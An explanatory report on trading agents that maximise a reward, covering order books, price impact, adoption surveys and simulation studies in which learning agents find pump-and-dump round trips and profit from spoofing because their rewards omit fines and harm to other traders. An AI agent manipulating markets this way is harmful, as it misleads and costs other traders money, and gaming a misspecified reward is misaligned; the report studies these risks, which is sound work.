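# Market manipulation and liquidity failure caused by trading agents that maximise a reward

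## What is a trading agent that maximises a reward, and what market does it act in?

A trading agent is a computer program that buys and sells on a financial market without a person approving each order. Many follow instructions a programmer wrote in advance. Others learn by trial and error which trades raise a score set by their designers, usually profit after costs. Engineers call the score a reward and the training method reinforcement learning.

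These agents raise two concerns. The first is manipulation, because an agent may find a way to make money by misleading other traders, even though nobody asked it to. The second is a failure of liquidity, the ease of trading a given quantity quickly without moving the price much. If many agents withdraw their offers to buy at the same moment, anyone who still has to sell may find hardly any buyers. Both problems depend on how an exchange turns orders into prices.

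### The order book

Most modern exchanges keep a limit order book, a running list of all unfilled offers to buy and sell. A limit order is an offer to trade a stated quantity at a stated price or better. It waits in the book until someone accepts it or its owner cancels it, so it may never trade. A market order trades immediately at the best available price.

The bid is the highest price that any waiting buyer offers, and the ask is the lowest price that any waiting seller will take. The spread is the gap between them, and the mid-price, halfway between them, is usually treated as the asset's price. Depth is the quantity waiting at each price. When several orders wait at the same price, the exchange fills the oldest first, so a trader cares about an order's place in the queue as well as its price.

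A liquid market has a narrow spread and a deep book. *Studies of the limit order book around large price changes* (2009) notes that limit orders generally add liquidity, while market orders and cancellations remove it. Because traders can cancel their limit orders, 1,000 shares shown for sale in the book may be gone a second later.

Traders also use the order book to predict prices. According to *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2026), the next price movement is more likely to be upward when more volume waits on the bid side than on the ask side. Some programs trade on this imbalance, so they respond to orders that have not traded and may never trade.

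Much of the waiting volume belongs to market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell. A market maker who buys at $99.99 and sells at $100.01 earns two cents on each pair of trades. The stock that market makers hold between buying and selling (their inventory) loses value if the price falls, so they try to keep it small.

### Price impact

Suppose the best bid for a share is $99.99, and sellers have offered 200 shares at $100.01, 300 at $100.03 and 500 at $100.10. A trader sends a market order to buy 1,000. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) explains that trades take place at the prices of the waiting orders. The price per share therefore rises as the purchase uses up the cheaper offers in the order book. The trader pays $20,002 plus $30,009 plus $50,050, or $100,061. That is $100.061 a share, about five cents more than the lowest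 ask when the trader sent the order.

The purchase has also emptied all three price levels. If the next offer is at $100.15, the spread has widened from 2 cents to 16 and the mid-price has risen from $100.00 to $100.07, without any news about the company. The change in price that a trader's own orders cause is called price impact.

*Price Impact* (Bouchaud, 2009) gives three reasons why prices tend to rise after someone buys. The buyer may have forecast a rise that was coming anyway. The purchase may reveal private information, which leads other traders to revise their valuations. Or the purchase may raise the price mechanically, because it adds demand when the supply of offers is limited. Trading on electronic markets is anonymous, so other traders cannot tell an informed trade from an uninformed one that looks the same. Bouchaud argues that the two must therefore move the price by the same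 amount on average. This means a purchase with no information behind it can still lead other traders to raise their prices.

Bouchaud also relates impact to the spread. If a market maker expects a purchase of a certain size to raise the price by one cent and a sale of that size to lower it by one cent, they need to quote one cent above and one cent below the current price to avoid losing money on average. The spread is then twice the expected impact, so it widens when market makers expect larger impact.

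How does impact grow with the size of the order? A well-known model that Kyle published in 1985 makes it proportional to volume and permanent. Measurements disagree on both counts: impact fades with time, and it rises less than proportionally. A common rule of thumb for whole orders is

impact ≈ A × σ × √(v / V)

where v is the size of the order, V the volume that the market trades in a day, σ the typical daily price movement and A a number close to one. On that rule an order for 1% of a day's volume, in a share that typically moves 2% a day, shifts the price by about 0.2%. An order four times as large shifts it by 0.4%.

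Even very liquid markets offer little for immediate sale, so large investors split their orders. *Market Impact in a Latent Order Book* (2018) describes how a trader cuts an order into small "child orders", each of which pushes the price a little, so that the average price paid is worse than the price when the trader decided to buy. The difference is called the execution shortfall. A program that splits orders this way is called an execution algorithm.

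### Four kinds of trading program

The simplest trading programs follow fixed rules. A time-weighted average price program, a standard tool of banks and hedge funds, divides a position into equal blocks and offers one block for sale at each time step. In *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, Cheridito and Weiss (2025) use as a benchmark a version that sells whatever is left at the end with a market order. The programmer may have had profit in mind, but the program has no score to maximise.

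A second design uses a statistical model to forecast the return on a share and a fixed rule to convert the forecast into an order, for instance "buy if the expected gain exceeds the cost of trading". *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes this kind of forecasting as the conventional approach in quantitative finance. Training optimises the accuracy of the forecast. That score does not measure the program's own orders or their effect on the price.

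A learning agent maximises a reward in the literal sense. Training scores its trading with a reward, and the agent learns its strategy from that reward instead of following rules that someone wrote. If an order moves the price or changes what other traders do next, the consequences affect the reward, which shapes the agent's later behaviour.

It is less clear whether language-model agents maximise a reward. In these agents, a large language model chooses actions to pursue a goal given in words. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe a platform they built, on which 3,505 such agents traded cryptocurrency for 21 days. About every five minutes, software gave the model a text containing market data and the owner's settings and instructions, and the model had to answer with exactly one command: buy, sell or observe. Every account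 used the same model, and its weights stayed frozen, so a profitable trade could appear in the next text but could not change the model.

A language model told to make money does not maximise profit in the strict sense, because the goal is part of its input and no calculation adjusts the model towards it. How the model acts on that goal has to be tested by experiment. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) put language models into a simulated stock market as value investors, momentum traders and market makers, and found that they kept to their assigned strategies even when this lost them money. He concludes that they optimise for following instructions accurately. This is limited evidence about models told to make money, because an agent told to act as a momentum trader has followed its instructions even if it loses money.

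Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, come closer to a direct test because they told all their agents to maximise earnings. The agents still tended to sell shares that had risen since purchase and keep those that had fallen, a well-documented human habit called the disposition effect. A pure profit-maximiser would ignore what it had paid. The simulated share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per period and cash earned 5%, so the share's fundamental value was 0.7 / 0.05 = 14. Ouyang and Sui could enlarge or shrink price bubbles by rewording the agents' instructions.

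Results from trading at live prices suggest the same thing. Barton and colleagues followed a second group of agents, most of them trading with play money. The agents' median position had leverage of five (a stake five times the capital behind it) in both calm and wild markets, whereas a trader weighing profit against risk would ordinarily borrow less when prices swing more. Leverage did change with a risk setting that the user chose. Language-model agents may still do harm, since an instruction to make money steers them towards profit. But their behaviour also depends on wording, settings and habits absorbed from human text, so a theorem about profit-maximisers may not describe them well.

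A trading agent built on a language model can also be a learning agent. Besides prompting, Xia and colleagues list two ways of adapting a language model to trading that change its weights: further training on financial examples, and reinforcement learning on returns. *Trading-R1* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used both. In the last stage of training, its model made recommendations ranging from "strong buy" to "strong sell", and its reward depended on labels computed from market prices and adjusted for volatility. The model learned from historical prices, which its recommendations could not affect. FLAG-Trader, described in *Design and Empirical Study of a Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Investment System* (2026), uses trading returns directly to update a language model.

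### How reinforcement learning works

The market-making agent in Cheridito and Weiss's 2026 paper illustrates the four basic elements of reinforcement learning. The state is the information available at a given moment, which includes the bid and ask, the depth at the nearest price levels, the recent flow of orders and cancellations, the agent's inventory, and the queue position of each of its orders. An action divides a fixed number of lots (the smallest tradable units) among market orders, limit orders at several prices on either side, and lots kept out of the market. The reward is a single number the agent receives after each action. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of every possible action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over the trading period.

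An agent trained on historical data cannot learn how other traders would react to its orders, because the data only record what those traders did without it. At best, it can learn about the waiting orders it uses up. Cheridito and Weiss therefore train agents in simulated markets with several types of artificial trader, including "tactical" traders who respond to imbalances in the order book. In these markets, as on an exchange, the agent's orders change what other traders do.

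Q-learning is the easiest version to follow by hand. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. Each entry estimates the immediate and future reward from taking that action in that state. Byrd (2022) points out in *Learning Not to Spoof* that the agent needs only a consistent label for every state and every action to start. In Byrd's experiments, the state is a handful of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the agent holds stock and whether it has unfilled orders. The actions include buying at once, placing a bid just below the market, selling, cancelling and doing nothing.

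After each action the agent corrects the table entry:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions available in that state. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate.

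For example, an agent might hold stock and have a table that puts the value of selling in its current state at 2.00. It sells and receives a reward of 5.00, and the best entry for the next state is 3.00. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, this sale implies a value of 5.00 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 7.70, which is 5.70 above the old estimate. The agent adds a tenth of that gap to the entry for selling, raising it from 2.00 to 2.57.

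The term for the next state gives an action credit for the value of the state it leads to. Suppose placing a bid costs a cent in fees, earns nothing, and tends to lead to the state in which selling is now worth 2.57. If the bid's entry is zero, one update raises it to 0.1 × (−0.01 + 0.9 × 2.57), or about 0.23. The agent can therefore learn to regularly take an action that, by itself, only loses money.

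Some randomness keeps the agent from settling on a strategy too early. In one common scheme, the agent takes a random action a small fraction of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest entry in the table. Real order books have far too many states for a table, so larger systems use a neural network instead. Other systems, including Cheridito and Weiss's, adjust the policy directly and use a second network to estimate how well it is doing.

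### What the rewards contain

The most obvious reward is profit minus costs. Byrd's agent receives the dollar gain or loss whenever it closes a position, minus a small charge for each request it sends to the exchange.

Profit makes little sense as a reward for an execution algorithm, because someone else has already decided what to sell. The reward in Cheridito and Weiss's 2025 paper compares the proceeds with the bid when selling began. If the bid was $99.99 and the agent sold at $99.95 on average, its total reward is −0.04 per share.

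A market maker's reward usually includes a penalty for inventory. In Cheridito and Weiss's 2026 paper the reward for each time step is

r = (1/M) × [ cash from trades + change in the value of the inventory − γ × |inventory| ]

where M is the largest number of lots the agent can place at once, the mid-price sets the value of the inventory, and γ (unrelated to the discount above) sets the strength of the penalty. They report that the penalty makes profits steadier but lower on average. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a more favourable result, in which a penalty term raised profitability while it held inventory in check. Presumably the effect depends on the simulated market and on the form of the penalty.

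None of these formulas accounts for the law, and they include other traders only through prices and completed trades. A sale at $100.05 adds the same amount to the reward whether the price rose on good news or because the agent's own orders misled the buyer. Byrd's charge on every request makes orders that end in cancellation slightly expensive but doesn't prohibit them. Computer scientists use the term "reward misspecification" for such a gap between what a reward measures and what people want, and Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, link it directly to the risk of unintended manipulation.

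### Spoofing, pump-and-dump and benchmark manipulation

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) defines market manipulation as a strategy that traders use to alter the price of securities. Any large order moves the price to some extent, so the term is normally reserved for trading whose purpose is to change the price, or in which the trader deceives others to change it.

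Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. A spoofer who owns shares might place large bids just below the market price, wait for other traders to raise their prices in response to the apparent demand, then sell the shares and cancel the bids.

In a pump-and-dump, a trader buys an asset, drives up its price and sells it for more. The familiar version relies on false rumours, but Tsaknaki and colleagues study one that uses only trades. The trader starts and ends with no holdings, and any expected profit comes from the price impact of the trader's own orders.

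Benchmark manipulation targets a published reference price, such as a closing price, that determines payments on other contracts. The manipulator may lose money on the trades that move the benchmark but earn more than that loss on the contracts tied to it.

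## Are learning agents already trading in real markets?

Many firms rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions, according to *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for the wholesale markets. It is much harder to find out how many of those programs learned their strategy from a reward, or let a language model choose the orders. The evidence at the end of 2026 suggests that few large regulated firms let such agents trade freely. Language-model agents do trade in cryptocurrency and prediction markets, where anyone with a laptop can run one, but the published estimates of how many there are aren't very reliable.

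### How close AI gets to the order

The question is hard to answer partly because "AI" covers many programs that never handle orders. The DESK's *ICMA 2026* (2026) reports that Louise Drummond, head of investment execution at Aberdeen Investments, told an industry conference that the firm adopted "no-touch" trading in 2023, mainly for passive funds and low-value trades. Aberdeen has also built AI agents, but she described them as taking over laborious tasks for the team and speeding up data analysis. The firm could truthfully tell a survey that it automates trading and uses AI agents, although neither answer would mean that an agent decides what to buy.

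Within trading itself, forecasting is the use that practitioners most often mentioned to FMSB. For example, a learned model may predict prices and volumes for an execution algorithm that tries to match the day's volume-weighted average price. Conventional code still splits the order and decides when to send each piece. The model is scored on forecast accuracy, so it gets no reward for misleading other traders.

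Some models do choose actions. A smart order router decides which exchange should receive each piece of an order, and in many cases firms were already using AI for such choices at scale before the recent advances. Programs that use reinforcement learning, which are learning agents in the strict sense, have also been used in live trading. In 2020 RBC Capital Markets, a Canadian investment bank, launched Aiden, an execution algorithm that it said was built on reinforcement learning. It is unclear how many others there are, because the surveys discussed below do not count firms that use reinforcement learning to execute orders or make markets.

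As FMSB understood it in February 2026, firms were not using generative AI, which includes large language models, in direct trading. It also reported that no AI system then in use traded fully autonomously. Human traders could intervene, and orders had to pass separate controls on price, order size and total risk before reaching the market.

The people FMSB spoke to run these systems, so their testimony is informed. But they were describing their own controls to a body they belong to, and the review argues that AI in trading does not clearly need separate regulation, a conclusion most of them would presumably welcome.

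### Where the 52% comes from

A news report carried by Euronext gave a much higher figure, stating that 52% of finance firms already use agentic AI. The figure comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). The news report set it beside remarks from a speech about AI that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, gave on 30 June 2026, but Breeden did not use the figure herself.

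The Centre surveyed 352 financial firms online between October 2025 and January 2026, of which 203 were fintechs (technology-based financial companies) and 149 were traditional institutions such as banks and insurers. It asked how far each firm had got in adopting different kinds of AI, including agentic AI, by which it meant systems that pursue a goal through their own sequence of steps. Some 29% were piloting agentic AI and 23% had gone further, a total of 52%. The question covered every purpose, so an insurer testing an agent that sorts claims would count the same as a hedge fund whose agent buys shares.

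On a separate survey question, 106 firms, roughly four in ten of those that answered, said they were at least piloting AI for "trading and portfolio intelligence". That category covers any kind of AI, and includes analysis as well as placing orders. Firms also reported using agentic AI more widely than reinforcement learning. The Centre thinks this may be because ready-made products from AI vendors take less engineering.

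The survey cannot show what share of firms have agents that trade, and 52% may be too high even as a measure of agentic AI in general. Participation was voluntary, and the Centre recruited partly through partner organisations and LinkedIn. Firms assessed their own progress, and the Centre reviewed their answers for consistency but did not independently verify them. The Centre warns that firms already engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond, and that smaller institutions make up a relatively large part of the sample.

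In *Agents of change*, Breeden said that trading firms "mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, such as research", though she added that this could change quickly. Her footnote for the claim leads to FMSB's review, so her statement and the review are one piece of evidence, and the speech is not confirmation by a supervisor with data of its own.

### What supervisors have counted

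The best count of AI uses in trading comes from a survey by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the European Union's markets supervisor, and several national supervisors. In the third quarter of 2025 they asked firms in securities markets what they used AI for, and received about 730 responses. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) lists 836 uses, about half of them in production and nearly all the rest in development or testing. Ten were for algorithmic trading and three for high-frequency trading, together about 1.6% of the total. Drafting, summarising and data processing were far more common, and 45% of the firms reported no AI uses, even in development.

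ESMA also asked about agents, which it defined as language models with access to tools, such as the ability to run code or perform trades. About 17% of the uses met that definition, most of them internal to the firm. Firms said that no human was in the loop in a tenth of these agentic uses, or around 14 across the survey. ESMA does not report whether any of those 14 involved trading.

These numbers are low, but they come from an odd sample. More than half of the responses came from Portugal, Malta and Ireland, and only 18 came from Germany and the Netherlands combined. Nearly two-thirds of the firms had fewer than 50 employees. ESMA also counted uses rather than orders, so a program that trades all day at a large market maker counts the same as an experiment at a small fund. A few learning agents at firms that trade heavily could therefore account for a lot of trading but barely affect these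 numbers.

In Britain the main official judgement comes from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. The *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), published in April, reports that the committee saw "little evidence" that firms were using complex deep learning, generative AI or agentic AI for core trading and investment decisions. The committee thought this was largely because firms judged that, in important uses, the risks of systems they could neither interpret nor predict outweighed the potential gains. It expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly, once better technology changed that judgement, and it asked for further work on agentic AI in payments and financial markets.

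By its meeting on 19 November, the committee had changed its language, noting in the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) that UK financial firms were "increasingly adopting AI models and agents". The committee was discussing operational risk (agents that act against their users' intentions, cyber attacks, dependence on a few suppliers), so the remark doesn't show that agents had begun to trade. Its discussion of AI did not revisit the question of core trading, and the spring judgement remains its most specific statement on the subject.

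The British survey figures are older still. The Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75% of firms used AI of some kind, up from 58% in 2022. The sample was 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The committee said in the spring that the two authorities would repeat the survey in 2026, and the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* describes the repeat survey as still under way.

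The Dutch markets supervisor, the AFM, mentions learning agents more directly in *AI in Capital Markets*, an overview of risks that includes harmful outcomes from self-learning trading algorithms and the spread of agentic AI into high-speed markets. But the AFM defines a risk as something that can lead to undesirable outcomes, so the entries show what it worries about and do not measure what Dutch firms do.

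Traders interviewed late in the year were sceptical too. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts* (Risk.net, 26 November), St. Clair (2026) reports that they expect the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. Traders are not neutral judges of how soon a machine could do their job, but their worry about rogue agents matches the caution among firms that the Bank's committee had described in the spring, and it might keep adoption slow even if the technology were ready.

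### Crypto and prediction markets

All of this evidence concerns firms, most of them regulated. An individual doesn't need a compliance department's approval to run a trading agent, and doing so costs much less than it used to.

In CNA's 2026 commentary *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, a hydrologist in Calgary who had never traded describes building an AI trading system with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It trades on prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. The system gathers news and social-media posts, and a language model estimates the probability of the event and decides when the market price is wrong. A standard betting formula sets the stake, and the system sends the orders day and night without supervision.

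The commentary shows that one person can put a language-model agent into a real market in under a week, and the agents on Barton and colleagues' platform show the same for cryptocurrency on a larger scale. The commentary gives no trading results, so it doesn't show whether the Calgary agent trades well. Barton and colleagues' model did not learn from its profits, and nothing in the commentary suggests that the Calgary agent does.

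The CNA commentary gives two second-hand figures for automated trading on Polymarket. It says that 14of the 20 most profitable accounts are "reportedly" bots, without naming a source. It also says that AI agents operate more than 30% of wallets (the accounts from which users trade), and credits this figure to LayerHub, an analytics platform, "based on CoinDesk's data". CoinDesk is a cryptocurrency news outlet. The commentary doesn't say when the count was made or how anyone told bots from people.

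Even if the counts are right, both figures could include fixed-rule bots mistaken for AI agents. A bot that buys whenever two related contracts are priced inconsistently, for instance, can trade around the clock and look just like an AI agent. Activity patterns might show that a program is trading, but they can't easily show whether a language model is choosing the trades. One person can also open many wallets, so 30% of wallets could be a much smaller share of users and almost any share of the money. The top 20 accounts are a selection of winners, so they are weak evidence about the rest. The figures make it plausible that bots are common on Polymarket, but they do not establish how many are language-model agents, and neither figure measures learning agents in the strict sense.

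The hydrologist's stronger point is that official monitoring of AI in finance mostly follows regulated firms, while hobbyists have no duty to report what they run. That is a fair criticism of the surveys described above, none of which would have picked up the Calgary system. The hydrologist also argues, with thin support, that the same agents are spreading to currencies, shares and credit. The commentary cites an estimate that algorithmic trading makes up 70% to 80% of activity in the spot currency market, but that figure includes every execution algorithm that follows a fixed schedule.

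### Is there a confirmed case of harm?

None of the official assessments discussed here identifies a learning agent or a language-model agent that has manipulated a real market or caused a disorderly move. Breeden described the danger as something that might happen if agents responded alike to the same trigger. The disturbances that the Bank of England's committee discussed in November had more familiar explanations. Hedge funds had amplified a sharp fall in AI-related shares after the US midterm elections by cutting their borrowing, and there was evidence from South Korea that funds that borrow to magnify the market's daily moves can deepen a fall when they rebalance.

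How reassuring this is depends on whether anyone would have noticed misconduct. The surveys asked firms what technology they had adopted, not whether misconduct had occurred. A firm whose agent had learned to spoof might not know, and if it did, it would be unlikely to report it in a survey.

Spoofing would also be hard to spot from outside. Other traders might see a large bid vanish just after a sale, but the market is anonymous, so they can't tell whether both came from the same account. The cancellation could also be innocent, since market makers constantly cancel orders as prices change.

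The exchange and its supervisor are better placed to detect spoofing, because they can find out which member firm sent each order. With enough examples they might establish a pattern. But the order records would look the same whether a programmer had written the strategy, a person had typed in the orders, or an agent had learned it by trial and error. To tell these apart, an investigator would need the program, its reward function and its training history. Firms guard all three because their profits depend on them. The DESK's report from the conference where Drummond spoke mentions that some in the market may be trying to keep their AI practices quiet.

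Even access to the program might not show whether training produced a misleading order. FMSB expects practical limits on attempts to explain how complex models reach decisions, and recommends that firms concentrate on monitoring what the models do. Learned components also tend to be parts of larger systems made mostly of conventional code, so a misleading order may come from the forecast, from the rule that acted on it, or from both. A firm could detect the behaviour and switch the program off without ever finding out whether training had caused it, and to outsiders the episode would have looked like a few cancelled orders.

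## Why would an agent that only maximises profit end up manipulating prices?

There are three reasons to expect a profit-maximising agent to manipulate prices. Its trades move the price, and in some markets it can profit from that movement alone. Its unfilled orders also move the price, because other traders read the order book. And a typical reward leaves out the fines and the losses to other people that would count against manipulation.

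All three steps work in simulated markets that researchers built to study them. The first step is the least likely to work in real markets, mainly because of the bid-ask spread and the way price impact builds up over a large order.

### Profiting from one's own price impact

Later papers on this subject mostly take their definition from Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*. A round trip is a series of purchases and sales that add up to zero, so the trader finishes with the same holdings as at the start. A price manipulation is a round trip with a positive expected profit. In symbols, the trades q₁, …, q_N sum to zero and

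E[ −(p₁q₁ + … + p_N q_N) − c ] > 0

where pₙ is the price of trade n, purchases count as positive, and c is the fixed cost of trading. The trader in this model has no private information and no opinion about where the price is heading. They only know how prices respond to trades.

This definition is broader than the ordinary meaning of manipulation because it doesn't require intent or deception. A program can therefore meet it without having any concept of misleading anyone.

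Whether a trader can profit just by buying shares and selling them again depends on how price impact grows with the size of a trade. Suppose a share costs $100.00 and each trade moves the price permanently, in proportion to the square root of its size, so that a trade of one share moves the price by 1 cent and a trade of four moves it by 2 cents. A trader buys 16 shares one at a time, paying $100.01, $100.02 and so on up to $100.16, or $100.085 on average. They then sell in four blocks of four. Each block lowers the price by 2 cents, so the blocks sell at $100.14, $100.12, $100.10 and $100.08, or $100.11 on average. The trader makes 2.5 cents a share without knowing anything about the company.

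If impact were proportional to size, each block of four would lower the price by 4 cents. The average selling price would fall to $100.06, and the trader would lose 2.5 cents a share. Huberman and Stanzl proved more generally that when permanent impact stays the same over time, only a linear relation between trade size and impact rules out manipulation. The temporary part of the impact, which affects the price of a trade but not later prices, can take more complicated forms.

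Linear price impact can also allow profitable manipulation if liquidity changes during the day. In one example, the price starts at 10, and each unit bought in the first two periods raises it by 1. In the third period, trades don't move the price at all. A trader buys one unit at 11 and another at 12, then sells both at 12, for a profit of 1. A trader who knows when liquidity will increase can therefore push the price up beforehand, then sell when trades move the price less.

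### A worked example with 21 trades

Tsaknaki and colleagues studied a market with very concave impact. A trade of size v permanently moves the price by 0.0001 × v^0.1 in the direction of the trade, so a trade ten times as large moves the price only 26% further. The trader also pays a temporary cost of 0.0003 × v per unit, and random noise moves the price at every step. The round trip takes 21 steps.

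If the trader buys at one constant speed and then sells at another, the best plan is to buy 0.1836 units a step for 18 steps and sell 1.1014 units a step for the last 3. Both sides come to about 3.304 units. The purchases raise the price by

18 × 0.0001 × 0.1836^0.1 ≈ 0.00152

and the sales lower it by

3 × 0.0001 × 1.1014^0.1 ≈ 0.00030

After the temporary cost, the agent buys at an average of 0.00077 above the starting price and sells at an average of 0.00109 above it. The difference of about 0.000315 a unit gives an expected profit of about 0.00104 on 3.304 units.

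That profit depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 1 and everything else unchanged, the same 21 trades would lose about 0.001. With an exponent of 0.5, which is closer to the square-root rule of thumb for whole orders, the best two-speed plan would earn about 0.00006, roughly a twentieth as much. Trading on a larger scale doesn't help, because the temporary cost grows with the square of the size and eventually exceeds any gain.

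### What the learning agent learned

Tsaknaki and colleagues then trained a learning agent in this market for 500 trading periods. It could see its holdings, the time and the price, but had no information about the impact formula. By the end of training, it bought at each of the first 20 steps and sold everything at the last step.

They tested the trained agent in 1,000 new simulations at each of three levels of volatility. For comparison, they tested the two-speed plan, which assumes complete knowledge of the market, as well as plans based on impact estimates from 500 or 5,000 sample orders. The table gives average profits. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this far from zero if the true expected profit were zero.

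| Volatility | Learning agent | Two-speed plan | Plan from 500 orders | Plan from 5,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0020 | 0.0005 (p = 0.001) | 0.0013 (p = 0.01) | −0.1071 | 0.0013 |
| 0.0030 | 0.0005 (p = 0.01) | 0.0014 (p = 0.07) | −0.2562 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0168 | 0.0011 (p = 0.40) | 0.0032 (p = 0.48) | −0.5942 | −0.4082 |

At the two lower levels the agent made a small profit that chance is unlikely to explain. It also did far better than the plan that estimated the impact formula from the same number of examples. Knowing the right type of formula was of little use when the estimates were poor. (Tsaknaki and colleagues call the two-speed plan's profit at the middle level statistically significant, but a p-value of 0.07 misses the usual threshold of 0.05.)

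At the highest volatility level, the profits of both the agent and the two-speed plan were indistinguishable from luck, even though the plan used complete knowledge of the market. This matters because that level is the one Tsaknaki and colleagues derived from real data, the volatility of Microsoft shares in April 2018. The agent's successes came at levels five to nine times lower.

The agent may well have learned the same strategy at all three levels of volatility. The standard deviation of its profits was 0.0051, 0.0077 and 0.0434, about 2.6 times the volatility in each case. We would expect this if it made nearly the same trades every time and only the noise around them changed.

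There is a more serious problem with the claim that the agent discovered manipulation. When a trader buys v units at price S, their cash changes by about −S × v − 0.0003 × v², since purchases cost money. The reward in training was

r = S × v − 0.0003 × v²

The first term has the opposite sign, so the agent was rewarded for spending money. Each step's reward, considered alone, is highest when the agent buys. Tsaknaki and colleagues note the connection between the sign and the buying, and when they reversed the sign, the agent sold first instead. An agent interested only in profit would have no reason to prefer either direction, because swapping a plan's buys and sells in this market leaves its expected profit unchanged.

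The agent also did not have to learn to sell at the end, because a rule required it to finish with no holdings. A reward that favours buying, combined with a forced sale, produces the basic pattern of a pump-and-dump even if the agent has learned nothing about price impact.

Two details support a more generous reading. First, twenty equal purchases and a single sale are profitable in this market only if each purchase is smaller than about 0.137 units, and the agent could have bought up to 15. Its purchases must therefore have been small, which the reward formula doesn't obviously explain. Second, the reversed reward is very close to the true cash flow, and the agent trained on it made trades of a similar size in the other direction, which presumably would also have been profitable. But the paper shows only the size and direction of those trades and doesn't test whether they made a profit.

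The experiment therefore makes it plausible that a simple learning agent could find a profitable manipulation with little data. To show that an agent seeking cash finds one, researchers would need to train the agent and test it on the same cash flow.

### Moving the price without trading

Each purchase in a pump-and-dump costs money. Spoofing costs less because the false orders don't have to be filled, but it works only if other traders respond to them.

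Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, tested spoofing in a simulated market with two types of trader. One type ignores the order book and sets its prices from its own noisy estimate of the asset's value, plus a random margin. The other type also uses recent orders and trades to estimate the chance that an order at each price will be filled. The spoofer places a bid for 200 units one tick (the smallest price step) below the best bid, and moves it whenever the best bid changes. This bid is much larger than the average number of units waiting on each side of the book without the spoofer, which is 12 in a market with 28 traders and 30 in a market with 65.

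Gu, Wang and colleagues explain in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (2024) why the large bid misleads the second type of trader. These traders treat a bid as rejected if it goes unfilled for too long. With 200 apparently rejected bids just below the market price, any lower bid seems to have no chance of being filled, so they bid higher, which raises the price.

In Wang and Wellman's simulations, whenever some traders read the order book, the price rose after the spoofer arrived. The effect was larger with 28 traders than with 65. Where most traders read the book, the effect grew for much of the trading period because traders also learned from each other's inflated bids. Traders who ignored the book were not fooled and gained by selling at the higher prices.

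Spoofing slightly increased the profit of a strategy that was already profitable. Wang and Wellman had the spoofer buy below the asset's long-run average value, spoof for 1,000 time steps to raise the price, and sell above that value. In the 28-trader markets this earned an average of 206.1, compared with 201.8 for the same strategy without spoofing, a gain of about 2%. In the 65-trader markets it earned 50.5 instead of 46.3, a gain of about 9%. The assumptions also favoured the spoofer, who could react instantly and faced traders who ordered one unit at a time, so the false bids never traded.

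Gu and colleagues relaxed the assumption of instant reactions and varied the market's liquidity by adding a market maker and changing the gap between its best bid and ask and the spacing of its further orders. This gave nine markets, from very liquid to very thin, each with 24 ordinary traders. They compared three spoofers that placed the same false bid but priced their genuine sell orders differently. One used a fixed rule, one used the best price found by a systematic search, and one learned its pricing by reinforcement learning.

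The second and third spoofers made much more money in thin markets than in liquid ones. The best price for the genuine sell order rose from 10 ticks above the asset's estimated value in the most liquid market to 140 ticks above it in the thinnest. Traders who read the order book lost heavily to these spoofers in thin markets, while the price barely moved in the most liquid market.

All three spoofers made money in all nine markets. In liquid markets, their best strategy was to sell often at a small margin, much as an ordinary trader would, and some of the profit presumably came from that. The results therefore do not show that spoofing is profitable in every market.

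In both studies the researchers supplied the false bid themselves, so even Gu and colleagues' learning agent only had to decide how to profit from it. The two studies show that spoofing can be profitable in a market, and an agent that explores widely enough might discover this. In other simulations, agents have learned to spoof without being given the tactic.

### The penalty that the reward leaves out

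The risk of a fine or a prison sentence might deter a human trader who noticed the same opportunity, but a fine can deter an agent only if the reward includes it.

Suppose an agent gains 20 each time it spoofs, with a 1-in-10,000 chance each time of a fine of 1,000,000. The expected fine is 100, so spoofing loses 80 on average, and an agent whose reward includes the fine has a reason to avoid it. If the reward includes only trading profit, the agent scores +20 every time, however large the fine.

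Even an agent whose reward includes the fine may fail to learn from it. If the agent spoofs 500 times during training, there is a 95% chance that it is never fined, and then its experience is the same as if spoofing were legal. Unlike a person, who can avoid an offence after reading about the penalty, an agent that learns only by trial and error has to experience the penalty first.

With Q-learning and a learning rate of 0.1, a single fine during training would lower the agent's estimate of the value of spoofing by about 100,000, and from then on it would spoof only when it took a random action. Designers could instead subtract the expected fine of 100 from the reward for every spoofing attempt, so that what the agent learns doesn't depend on whether a fine happens to occur in training.

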